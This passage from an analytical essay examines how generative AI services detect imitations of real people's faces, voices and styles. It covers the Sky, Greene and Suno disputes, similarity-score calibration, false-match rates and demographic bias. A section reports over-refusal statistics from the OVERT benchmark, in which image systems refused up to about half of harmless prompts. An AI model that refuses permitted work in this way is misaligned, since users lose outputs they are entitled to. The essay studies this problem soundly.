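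This test works well for the patient. His family and friends will recognise the voice and be right about who is speaking. He doesn't have to read out a consent statement he can no longer pronounce, and an old template of his voice is no reason to block him. But a thief who uploaded the same recordings would get the same synthetic voice, and the service might not notice until the thief used it to ask a bank for money.

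The parody of the head of state is allowed because viewers recognise the target and the label marks it as a joke. They may well think worse of the head of state afterwards, but that is often the purpose of satire. A rule against degrading people therefore needs an exception for parody, or it would be most likely to ban the best ones. The Berlin court's reasoning also supports allowing this parody, since the joke is about the person whose likeness it uses. If somebody crops out the label and posts the speech as news, the new post is an impersonation, and whoever cropped it is responsible.

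## Whether similarity scores agree with what people recognise

A service that cares about its audience's judgement could still rely on similarity scores, as long as people usually recognise the person when the score is high and not when it is low. Two public disputes over synthetic voices and a handful of experiments suggest that scores match recognition fairly well for copies of a person but badly for different people who happen to be alike.

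### Sky and 600 actresses

In May 2024, after Scarlett Johansson objected to ChatGPT's Sky voice, NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare the two voices. The researchers used several AI models to compare samples of Sky from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than those of 98% of the others, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024).

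That leaves about a dozen actresses who were at least as close. The models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above Johansson, yet the public argument was about Johansson. The sound of the voices may not fully explain why. She had voiced an AI operating system in the 2013 film *Her*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" on the day of the launch. The film and the post gave many listeners a reason to think of Johansson before they compared the voices.

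Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, called the voices "similar but likely not identical". Sky's was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive, and Johansson's was slightly breathier. The researchers also estimated the length of each speaker's vocal tract from the sound and got the same result for both, though many other women presumably share it. A second expert found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024). The two findings are compatible, because a voice can be among the closest 2% in a large group and still fall below a program's threshold.

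The 98% figure also depends on who is in the group. Professional actresses are a sensible choice, since OpenAI says it hired one, but adding a hundred more with low, breathy voices could lower Johansson's rank without changing her voice or Sky's. The most informative comparison would have been with the actress OpenAI hired, but the company declined to name her, citing her privacy and safety. If Sky matched that actress's everyday voice far better than it matched Johansson's, it would be hard to doubt OpenAI's account of where the voice came from. That still wouldn't show whether the company had wanted someone who sounded like Johansson.

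### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

In September 2024, Google's NotebookLM began turning uploaded documents into podcast-style conversations between two synthetic hosts. Friends of David Greene, who hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, started asking him whether he had licensed his voice, TheWrap reported. He sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026, alleging that NotebookLM had cloned his voice. Google calls the allegations baseless, according to PC Gamer's *A radio host is suing Google for an AI-generated voice*. Its spokesperson says the male host's voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

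Greene's *Complaint* (2026) cites a forensic software company that reported a "confidence rating of 53-60%", on a scale from -100% to 100%, that Google had used his voice to train the system. An exhibit gives the numbers behind that range:

| Voices compared | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and NotebookLM's male host | weSpeaker | 0.61 |
| Greene and NotebookLM's male host | TitaNet | 0.60 |
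| Greene and NotebookLM's male host | Unnamed | 0.56 |
| Greene and NotebookLM's male host | SpeechBrain | 0.53 |
| A Martínez, another NPR host, and NotebookLM's male host | Not stated | 0.28 and 0.35 |
| A Martínez and Greene | Not stated | 0.24 and 0.34 |

These are evidently cosine similarities, which the company multiplied by 100 and called confidence. Unlike a probability, a cosine can be negative. A cosine of 0.60 means that the two embeddings are about 53 degrees apart, not that there is a 60% chance of anything. To calculate the probability of copying, the company would have needed a likelihood ratio and the prior odds of copying.

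The company treats any score above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It used that threshold for all four programs, although one program's threshold doesn't apply to another.

The company compared the synthetic host with four other male NPR presenters, and all of them scored well below Greene. The complaint describes this as "little to no similarity", which is hard to justify for Martínez's score of 0.35. Martínez also scored up to 0.34 against Greene himself, so some of the similarity may come from what male American broadcasters have in common. Four presenters is also a very small group in which to look for someone who matches the synthetic host by coincidence.

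Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used TitaNet on recordings of 220 Americans to find each speaker's closest match among the others. These pairs of different people had an average score of 0.6, the same as TitaNet gave for Greene and the NotebookLM host.

About half the speakers were men, so, very roughly, about one in a hundred unrelated men would score as high as Greene did. If the same held for broadcasters, around ten in 1,000 would be that close to the NotebookLM host by chance. The true number could be lower, because Barrington and colleagues compared recordings of the same sentence, which probably raised the scores. It could be higher, because radio presenters probably sound more alike than a random group of men.

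A better test would score the host against several hundred male broadcasters of about Greene's age, with similar accents and recording equipment. If Greene came first by a wide margin, coincidence would be harder to believe. If thirty others scored higher, the score of 0.60 would add little to his case.

The test should also include clones deliberately made from Greene's recordings. If these clones typically scored 0.85 against him, a score of 0.60 would be evidence against direct copying. Google could give the actor's ordinary recordings to a neutral expert, who could check whether they match the synthetic host better than Greene's do.

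Even if Greene ranked first, that would be weak evidence that the resemblance was deliberate. Listeners who had heard many broadcasters had already picked him out because the host sounded like him, so we would expect him to rank high even if the resemblance was accidental.

### "Trained on him" and "sounds like him"

The forensic company's chief executive concluded from these scores that Google's model "was trained on" Greene's voice. A speaker-comparison program can't establish that, because an actor who had never heard of Greene could naturally sound like him. Google could also have trained a model on thousands of hours of radio that included Greene and then given it an actor's voice that sounds nothing like his. Evidence about training would have to come mainly from Google's records of its data and of how it made the voice.

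Google tried to move the case to federal court, using the training allegation to argue that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, which federal copyright law governs. Judge Charles Breyer rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), dated 23 July, and sent the case back to state court. He held that Greene's claims concern the output, a voice that sounds like his, and that nobody can copyright a voice. Google objected that Bette Midler's case against Ford had involved a human mimic, but Breyer found that its reasoning applied to imitation in general.

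*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October that a California state judge had let the case continue. The judge overruled Google's demurrer, which argued that the complaint would have no legal basis even if all the facts it alleged were true. The ruling doesn't decide whether the voice is Greene's or whether Google imitated him on purpose.

Greene could therefore win without proving that Google trained on his recordings. His complaint alleges that Google deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". Evidence from listeners and from Google's casting process is more useful for that claim than the forensic scores are.

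The complaint's evidence from listeners varies in strength. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, wrote that one host "sounded eerily like" Greene, apparently unprompted. The complaint also cites a travel-industry site as comparing the host with Greene, but the quoted passage compares both hosts with "your typical NPR explainer", a way of speaking Greene shares with many of his former colleagues.

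### How listeners judge clones and strangers

Barrington and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the voices apart. They cloned all 220 speakers' voices from two short recordings each with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to fake a call from President Biden in January 2024. They then played 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some of the voices were synthetic.

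| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers from the median listener |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |
| A real recording and a clone of a different person | 4% |

Cheap voice clones usually passed for the person they copied. About 27% of the listeners accepted every cheap clone they heard, while 59% accepted every genuine pair of recordings.

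The third row matters most for Greene's case, because those strangers were selected using TitaNet for their similarity. Their average score equalled Greene's, yet listeners seldom took them for the same person. Some people did think the NotebookLM host was Greene, or at least that he had licensed his voice, so the host may share something with him that TitaNet doesn't measure. But millions of people have used NotebookLM, so even if only one in 1,000 noticed a resemblance, thousands would have noticed it. Greene's friends would be among the most likely to notice and tell him.

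Listeners can accept a speaker's identity and still suspect that the voice is AI-generated, so Barrington and colleagues tested this separately. Another 300 people, who had been given some examples and told that some clips were AI-generated, listened to single clips. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

Newer studies give little reason to expect people to do better. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), listeners couldn't reliably tell clones from human recordings and tended to call the clones human. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but didn't make their judgements more accurate. Both studies tested whether people can tell if a voice is real, so they help explain why a forged call sounds plausible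 but not why someone takes it for a particular caller.

### Familiarity and expectation

The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment had presumably never met the speakers, and they judged each clip straight after hearing a reference clip. A grandson who hears what sounds like his grandmother on the telephone has no reference clip, but he has years of memories of her voice. Those memories could help him notice a wrong vowel or an unlikely phrase, but they could also let him recognise her from very little and overlook what doesn't match.

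Knowing a speaker's voice may help people spot a fake, but their expectations can still mislead them. In an earlier experiment, people spotted fabricated political speeches on video with at least 80% accuracy. Barrington and colleagues point out that most listeners know those speakers well, but also that political speeches have their own cadences and content, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. Friends of Ula Hedwig, the backup singer in the Ford commercial, knew her voice but thought they were hearing Midler, because the song and its arrangement led them to expect Midler's voice.

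Expectation makes the evidence in both recent disputes harder to interpret. A listener who has read that Sky sounds like Johansson, or that Greene is suing Google, will probably hear the resemblance more easily. It is also much easier to say yes to "Does this sound like Scarlett Johansson?" than to name her when asked "Who does this sound like?" A platform that captions a clip with someone's name prompts its audience in roughly the same way, so a laboratory test without the caption could greatly underestimate how many people will recognise the voice.

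Greene's friends asked whether he had licensed his voice, so they recognised it without believing that he had recorded the programme himself. If Google's account is right, they were mistaken about where the voice came from and whether he had agreed to its use. A listening test in which people are only asked "Is this the same person?" would not detect that mistake.

### Look-alikes and disagreement over faces

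Face-recognition research has found something similar. In *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities*, Joshi, Rigau and colleagues (2022) took portraits of 32 pairs of unrelated look-alikes found by the photographer François Brunelle and ran them through three face-recognition systems. All three systems grouped the two faces together for 16 of the pairs. The people in those pairs were also genetically alike in some respects, so their resemblance wasn't just an accident of the photographs.

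For the other 16 pairs, at least one system disagreed with human judgement, since Brunelle had chosen everyone for looking alike. A service's verdict on a look-alike may therefore depend on which program it uses. (Grouping two portraits together is also a different test from passing a threshold, so the result doesn't mean that half the pairs could unlock each other's phones.)

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared the answers of 177 people with those of ten face-recognition networks. When both pictures in a pair showed the same person, people's rankings of how alike the pairs looked agreed modestly with the networks' rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Individual answers are noisy, so averaging them over many people might have given a closer match. When the pictures showed different people, the rankings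 no longer agreed.

Chen, Dong and colleagues found a weak link between voice programs' accuracy and listeners' judgements, which fits the same pattern. Developers train face and voice programs to tell people apart, so the training doesn't require them to rank strangers by similarity as people would.

The choice between similarity scores and human listeners therefore depends on what a service wants to know. When it checks whether its model has cloned a particular recording, it is comparing a person's voice with a possible copy, which is close to what the programs were trained to do. If it wants to know whether an actor sounds too much like a star, it is comparing two different people, and the scores are least trustworthy there. The Sky dispute was of the second kind if OpenAI's account is true, and so is Greene's dispute if Google's account is true.

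### Recognised but not scored, scored but not recognised

An impressionist can evoke a politician with a few long pauses and a favourite phrase, even in a voice with a very different pitch and resonance. ECAPA-TDNN and similar programs probably miss this kind of resemblance, because averaging over a whole clip discards most of the information about timing and order. A habit of trailing off at the end of a sentence, for example, hardly affects the embedding. Greene's complaint includes such traits, among them cadence, mannerisms and verbal tics, and a score of 0.60 neither confirms nor refutes that part of his claim.

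Caricature can also make similarity scores for faces disagree with what people recognise. Enlarging a prime minister's chin helps viewers recognise the person but makes the picture less like any photograph. A face recognition program may or may not recognise the exaggerated face, depending partly on whether its training data included drawings.

Such misses probably matter less for fraud than for advertising and satire. Someone who fakes a call to a relative will usually copy the sound of the voice, which the programs measure. An advertiser who only wants viewers to think of a celebrity can do that without copying the celebrity's voice or face, as Samsung did with its robot in a wig.

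Two voices can also get a high similarity score without any listener confusing them, as happened with most of Barrington and colleagues' matched strangers. Recordings that share a microphone, compression or a sentence can score higher for that reason, though listeners largely ignore these similarities. The score may also depend on real features of a voice that people hardly notice. A service that used TitaNet with a threshold of 0.55 would treat many of those strangers as matches and block outputs that almost nobody would have mistaken for the protected person.

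A higher threshold reduces these false alarms but misses even more impressions and caricatures. Measuring rhythm or word choice as well might help with the impressions, but someone would still have to find out how much weight people give to them. Voice researchers have long worked on this problem. *What Makes Your Voice Yours?* (Neuroscience News, 2016) quotes Jody Kreiman of UCLA on what people sound like: "There's no way to quantify what that means." Programs have since become much better at telling speakers apart, but predicting how a listener will perceive a voice is a separate problem.

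### Calibrating a score against listeners

A company could find out how well its own scores predict recognition by playing voices to people. The aim would be a curve giving the share of listeners, r, who recognise the person at each similarity score s. A common choice is the logistic curve:

r(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βs))

The study estimates α, which sets how readily people recognise speakers in general, and β, which sets how quickly recognition rises with the score. If β is close to zero, the score is useless for predicting whether people will recognise a speaker, even if the program verifies speakers accurately.

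The voices should include genuine recordings, good and poor clones, human impressions, and strangers who score close to the threshold. The company should fit a separate curve for each kind. A clone and an unrelated actor might both score 0.7 while listeners recognise the person in only one of them, and then no single threshold would work for both. Testing only clones against random strangers would hide this problem, because almost any program can tell them apart.

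One group of listeners should hear a clip with no name attached and say who, if anyone, it reminds them of. A second group should hear the same clip with a name suggested. The difference between their answers would measure the effect of expectation. That effect is large enough to matter if a service's users normally add captions. Both groups should also hear clips of unrelated voices, since people may name a famous actress whenever they hear a low, breathy voice.

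The number of listeners needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Estimating a recognition rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 400 independent answers. The company would learn little about Greene's voice from 400 answers about Johansson's, so the study also needs many speakers. The company should leave some speakers out when fitting the curve, then check whether the curve predicts how people respond to their voices.

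It also needs listeners who know the speakers. These are easy to find for celebrities, but for private people the company would have to recruit volunteers together with their friends and relatives. A grandmother might have only five relatives who would know her voice on the telephone. Five answers can't produce a reliable curve for one household, so the company would have to combine results from many families and accept that the resulting threshold will be wrong for some of them.

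## How many harmless outputs would be blocked, and at what cost

A score that predicts recognition well will still block many harmless outputs if the service compares each one with enough people. The share blocked is 1 − (1 − f)^N, the formula given earlier for a long list, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of people on the list. If a large image service protects 10,000 people, it will block 63% of harmless outputs even at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 1% at a rate of one in a million.

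NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives the formula. A harmless output gets through only if every comparison stays below the threshold. The probability of this is 1 − f for one comparison and (1 − f)^N for N independent comparisons. When N × f is small, the chance of a false match is close to N × f, so a list ten times as long causes about ten times as many wrong blocks. Grother (2026) applies this in *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, to a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, one innocent visitor in 2,000 matches a cheat, or five a day if 10,000 people visit each day.

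The best face programs can work at a false match rate of one in a million, but voice programs are much further from that rate. ECAPA-TDNN accepted about 95% of same-speaker pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000, and at that setting almost every harmless clip would match at least one of 10,000 voices. General-purpose models that compare faces may not be accurate enough for long lists either. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for such models, reports accuracy at false match rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and even the lowest of these is a thousand times too high.

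The formula doesn't fit every search program. According to NIST, a significant minority don't simply make N separate comparisons, and some adjust their scores so that the false alarm rate stays constant as the collection grows. Those that do presumably miss some true matches as a result. A service that used a program the formula doesn't fit would have to run real searches to measure its error rate.

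### Look-alikes, twins and crowds

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but an output that matches one protected person is more likely to match others who look or sound similar. An average-looking synthetic face may be close to dozens of people on the list, while a very unusual one is close to nobody.

Suppose a tenth of a generator's faces look average and have a false match rate of one in 1,000, while the rest never match anyone. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but a search of 10,000 people now blocks 10% of harmless outputs instead of 63%. The search blocks almost every average-looking face, so an illustrator whose main character has one will be refused repeatedly.

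The formula can also underestimate how many harmless outputs would be blocked. Developers usually measure f on photographs of real people, and a generator may produce ordinary faces more often than they occur in life. But in the *FaceKit* test, generated faces matched less often than real strangers did. Since the formula's estimate can be too low or too high, each generator needs its own test.

Identical twins are the extreme case. They make up about 0.7% of the US population, according to Grother, so a list of 10,000 Americans would include about 70 people with an identical twin. The model could block a famous person's twin from editing photographs of themselves.

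False matches are more likely in pictures of crowds, because the service has to search for every face. With 10,000 protected people and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match rises from 1% for one face to 26% for 30 faces. The chance may be even higher if the faces are very small, since Grother also warns that faces of, for example, 32 by 24 pixels can get high scores against the wrong person. A service could skip faces below a minimum size. It would miss some tiny likenesses, but few viewers would recognise them.

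### Two wrong blocks for every right one

Even a 1% false-block rate is high when imitations are rare. Suppose a service produces a million outputs, 5,000 of which imitate a protected person, and it blocks 95% of the imitations and 1% of everything else. It would correctly block 4,750 outputs and wrongly block 9,950.

It then blocks 4,750 imitations and 9,950 harmless outputs, so only about a third of the outputs it blocks are imitations. It misses another 250 imitations.

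Under the cost rule described earlier, this check does more good than harm only if a miss is at least 2.1 times as bad as a wrong block. For nine out of ten blocks to be correct, the service would have to cut its false-block rate to about 0.05% while still catching as many imitations. With 10,000 people on the list, that means about one false match in 19 million comparisons.

### Errors that fall on some people more than others

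An average of 1% can include much higher rates for some groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which programs searched a collection of about 350,000 people, born in four regions, for people who weren't in it. One program returned a false match for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. Another program's rate for any group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women.

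Some of that 200-fold gap comes from the collection, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. The program therefore had 3.4 times as many chances to make a mistake with East Asian women. If women mostly match others from their own region, adjusting for this leaves a gap of about 60 times. NIST also gives an example in which the rate for West African women is 19 times as high as for European women, even though the collection held only 10,675 West African women.

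The long-list formula can be adapted to groups by adding up, for each group on the list, its size times the rate at which its members match the person in the picture. Grother gives an example with two groups that never match each other:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Harmless searches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
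| Expected false matches | about 200 | about 8 |

Group A makes up a fifth of the list and half of the searches but gets 96% of the false matches.

In NIST's tests since 2019, most face recognition programs have had false match rates that vary by group. The 2019 report found higher rates for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the old and the very young. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these errors occur even with excellent photographs, and that one possible cause is having too few faces from a group in the training data. Some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which supports this explanation. Bad lighting mostly causes the opposite error, a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Generated portraits tend to be well lit, so false matches are the greater concern for a generator.

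British police had a similar problem with the search tool for their national database. The National Physical Laboratory tested it, and at one of the lower settings the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women), according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, was not told about the bias until late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office said it had since bought a program with no statistically significant bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

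Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had earlier lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A company that runs a generator could face a similar temptation. A looser threshold lets it report catching more imitations, while the extra mistaken blocks fall mainly on groups that may be a small share of its customers.

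NIST notes that a search system normally uses one threshold for everybody, because it can't adjust to whoever is in the picture. But a service knows who is on its protected list, so it could set a separate threshold for each person on it, testing each threshold against strangers of the same sex, age and ethnicity. That would even out the rate of wrong blocks across the list, but the service would miss more imitations of the people its program is worst at telling apart.

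The evidence on voices is more limited. *Fair-Gate* (2026) notes that speaker-verification programs can have systematically different error rates for men and women at a shared threshold. Some of this difference is hard to remove because sex affects a voice's pitch and resonance, which also help to tell speakers apart. A program trained to ignore everything related to sex may become less accurate. *InterBias-SV* (2026), a benchmark that tests speaker verification under combined conditions, warns that its own comparisons by gender and age don't establish fairness for any particular population. It adds that ratios become unstable when the comparison group's error rate is close to zero. This applies to the police figures too, since a few more false matches among white people would shrink the ratio considerably.

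Language and accent can also affect who gets blocked. OpenAI found that GPT-4o cut off too many non-English conversations. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), two commercial speech models answered about 6% of questions incorrectly for General American voices and 10% to 12% for Mandarin-accented ones. The test measured comprehension rather than speaker recognition, but a service that mishears a request may also misjudge it, for instance by mistaking an ordinary surname for a celebrity's.

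### Harmless requests that image models refuse

Systems also wrongly refuse requests before comparing any face or voice. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 4,600 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game *Minecraft*. They tested five image systems on 1,800 of these prompts (900 for the web version of DALL·E 3), and on harmful prompts made by altering them.

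| System | Refused harmless prompts | Responded safely to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

A safe response was either a refusal or a picture that a panel of three models judged harmless.

Systems that were safer on harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the developer version of DALL·E 3 did better than FLUX and Imagen on both measures, so a company can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. The two versions of DALL·E 3 also differed greatly, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public.

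These percentages are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. The systems are also old. *OVERT* has no category for likenesses, and its prompts about individual privacy concern sensitive information. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 88% of those prompts, but that isn't a refusal rate for pictures of real people. The Sony AI test comes closer to measuring that rate. It included requests for plain depictions of named celebrities, and Amazon's models refused nearly all of them.

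FLUX and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. For example, a scene about heroin smuggling in a video game was refused, while a realistic scene of smugglers planning their routes was accepted.

Speech adds another way to block harmless outputs by mistake. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio models on recordings in which the words sound harmful but the background noise shows that they aren't. A model that judges only the words will refuse these recordings. Similarly, a filter that ignored the laughing audience could block a comedian's impression of a president declaring war.

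### The people who would be turned away

When a generator wrongly blocks an output, someone usually goes without a picture or a recording, and how much that matters depends on whether they can use another one. A false face match can have far worse consequences in other settings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an 11-year-old girl searched in a shop and a grandmother jailed for nearly six months.

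Wrongly blocking an output harms some people much more than others, which an average can hide. A user who wants a generic tired detective can try again and lose half a minute, but a patient who has lost his voice has no substitute if the model refuses to recreate it. An actor who naturally sounds like a star may be blocked in every job and lose a large part of their income. Someone who shares a famous name might have to explain themselves each time they order a birthday card.

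Teachers, journalists and satirists usually want output that portrays a particular famous person. If it is blocked, a satirist often has no substitute. A history teacher can use a photograph of a president instead of a generated picture, but no photograph exists of a meeting that took place before cameras were invented.

OpenAI's 2025 upload classifier treated people whose age was in doubt as children. At launch, users couldn't edit realistic photographs of children, so some adults probably couldn't edit photographs of themselves.

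### What a missed imitation can cost

The harm from a miss can be much greater. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. If a wrong block does $10 of harm in lost time and annoyance, that fraud did as much harm as 2.5 million wrong blocks. But a list of celebrities would not have prevented it, because the fakes were of Arup's own staff.

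The same January, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post had more than 45 million views before the platform removed it. Because the images were not caught at the start, X then briefly blocked all searches for her name, a much cruder measure that also affected fans looking for her music. The faked Biden call that month told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary.

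Companies sometimes respond to the risk by dropping a feature. In July 2026, Meta withdrew one that let users make AI pictures of any public Instagram account they mentioned (Moon, 2026, *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*). This protects people who never agreed to be pictured, but it also takes the feature away from friends who were happy to appear in each other's pictures.

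Most imitations are very different from these. Suppose one in 1,000 is a fraud that costs $10,000 and the rest do no harm. The average miss then costs $10, the same as a wrong block in the example above. The check that made two wrong blocks for every right one would not be worth running, because it is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 2.1 times as much as a wrong block.

With sexual imagery, nearly every missed impersonation does serious harm, so a service can accept many more wrong blocks there than for other content. This is a good reason to set strictness by content, with a looser threshold for a landscape with a hiker in it than for a nude.

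### Blocking less, and what it costs

Protecting fewer people is the simplest remedy. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, cutting the list from 10,000 people to the 500 imitated most lowers the false-block rate from 1% to 0.05%. But everyone else loses their protection, including most of the people who can't afford a lawyer. Skipping comparisons with people of the wrong sex or age would keep everyone on the list but wouldn't help much, because false matches mostly occur between similar people.

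A service could instead keep the long list and send every match to a second check. Suppose this check confirms 95% of the real imitations and clears 90% of the false alarms. The next table shows the effect on the million outputs, assuming that the 500 most-imitated people account for 60% of all imitations:

| | Imitations blocked | Harmless outputs blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
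| 10,000 people, one check | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| 500 people, one check | 2,850 | about 500 | 85% |
| 10,000 people, two checks | about 4,510 | about 1,000 | 82% |

The second check is clearly better on these invented figures, because it removes most of the wrong blocks and lets through only about 240 more imitations. It works that well only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second face program trained on similar photographs would probably mistake many of the same look-alikes for the real person. A check of the words or the setting is more likely to help, though it may let through a harmful imitation whose content looks innocent.

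A false alarm does much less damage when it leads to a warning or a visible label instead of a block, because the user keeps the output. Warnings and labels are best suited to political material, where the harm comes mainly from false belief. They do little for someone shown in a fake sexual image, who is humiliated whether or not viewers know it is fake. A label that names the suspected person would also be a nuisance to an actor who merely looks like them.

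The service could also change the voice or face slightly until it no longer matches. A user who wanted nobody in particular would hardly notice, but a patient or an actor who needs the match would lose it. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes how an AI edit of a workplace photograph smoothed away the visible signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition. Tests by BBC Wales found that several AI tools removed visible differences from pictures. The edit of Morgan's photograph wasn't meant to prevent impersonation, but a filter that pushes faces away from a match could similarly damage the features that make a person recognisable.

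Rewriting the prompt has the same weakness. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

An appeal to a human reviewer is the fairest remedy for people a program repeatedly gets wrong, because they can supply contracts, medical letters or an explanation of the joke. But reviewers also make mistakes. Grother reports that programs are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. Reviewers may do better with faces they know well, and at ruling out a match because of a small feature such as a scar, so they are more useful for clearing an actor who resembles a famous star than for deciding whether two unfamiliar faces belong to the same person.

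Reviewing appeals would be a large but feasible task. At OpenAI's volume of more than 3 billion pictures a week, a false-block rate of 1% would affect about 30 million of them. If one user in a hundred appealed and each case took two minutes, the company would need about 250 full-time reviewers. It would also have to tell users why they were blocked, which many services don't do. Appeals also take time, so a satirist's picture may be approved only after the debate it was about is over.

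## Whether a style can identify a person

A service would wrongly block many more outputs if it tried to protect styles as well as faces and voices. Unlike a face, which two strangers rarely share, a style of writing or singing may be common to thousands of people, often because they learned from each other.

A newspaper columnist might write political satire, a genre that belongs to nobody, in a narrower style of her own. She might open with a recipe, call ministers by their first names and stop in the middle of an argument. A chatbot could imitate that style without mentioning her. It could also put her name on a column she didn't write, which would be a false signature even if the prose sounded nothing like hers. Or it could speak as her, answering readers as "I" and telling them what she thinks of her editor.

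As a style combines more habits, it becomes less typical of a genre and more typical of one person. Suppose a columnist has three habits, each shared by one in twenty of the 100,000 people who write columns. If the habits are independent, 5,000 columnists have the first, 250 have the first two and about 12 have all three. Habits tend to go together, so more people would actually share all three, but a long enough list of ordinary features can still single someone out. A signature or a first-person persona identifies someone without such a list, because it states who is speaking.

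### Typing a musician's name into Suno

Suno sells a program that generates songs from written prompts. On 31 August 2026, the musicians Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle sued the company in federal court. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the right of publicity, and none of its claims requires a song to reproduce a recording. FindLaw calls the theory ambitious because a court would have to accept that a model can use a musician's identity without a photograph, a direct voice clone or an exact recording.

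The musicians describe a series of tests in which the prompt was just a name. Suno returned a song, a written description of it and a picture. One example is an Isbell-style song called "Paper Bell", according to ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026). The musicians' lawyers chose which results to present, and some are much better evidence than others:

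| Prompt | What came back, according to the musicians | Could the words of the prompt explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel Kamakawiwo'ole | Gentle Hawaiian instrumentals with a ukulele | Largely, since the surname is Hawaiian |
| The Chicks | Country-pop with a fiddle and female harmonies; one song repeats the word "chicks" | The lyrics, yes; the fiddle, no |
| Ed Calle | Latin jazz, with a picture of a saxophone | Perhaps the Latin style, but not his instrument |
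| Michael Jackson, with a space after each letter | Two 1980s-style dance tracks called "Glovebox Moonwalk" | No |
| Tom Waits, spaced the same way | Blues rock in a gravelly, half-growled voice | No |

The musicians argue that since the prompt contained only the name, anything in the output that identifies the performer must come from how Suno built its system. This argument would be stronger with a control like the one Alper and colleagues used to test image models, in which they compared real names with similar invented ones. If "Ed Calle" reliably produced saxophones and an invented name such as "Ted Calla" didn't, the model would clearly have learned something about the man.

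Knowing who someone is isn't the same as imitating them, though. Latin jazz with a saxophone fits many players. The picture for Forsyth's song shows a smoky room with a bare wooden floor. The musicians link it to one of his performances in October 2023, but it would suit almost any blues singer. The Michael Jackson result is different because the lyrics mention a glove and the moonwalk, which point to him whatever the music sounds like. Whether the Waits result imitates him depends on the voice, which listeners would have to judge.

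In another test, somebody saved the vocals from a song that Suno had made for "The Chicks" and had the saved voice sing "Have you driven a Ford lately". Ford was also the advertiser in Bette Midler's case. A court that followed *Midler* would still ask whether the voice was recognisably that of The Chicks, and female country harmonies with a fiddle may not be enough to identify them.

### Suno's defence and the November ruling

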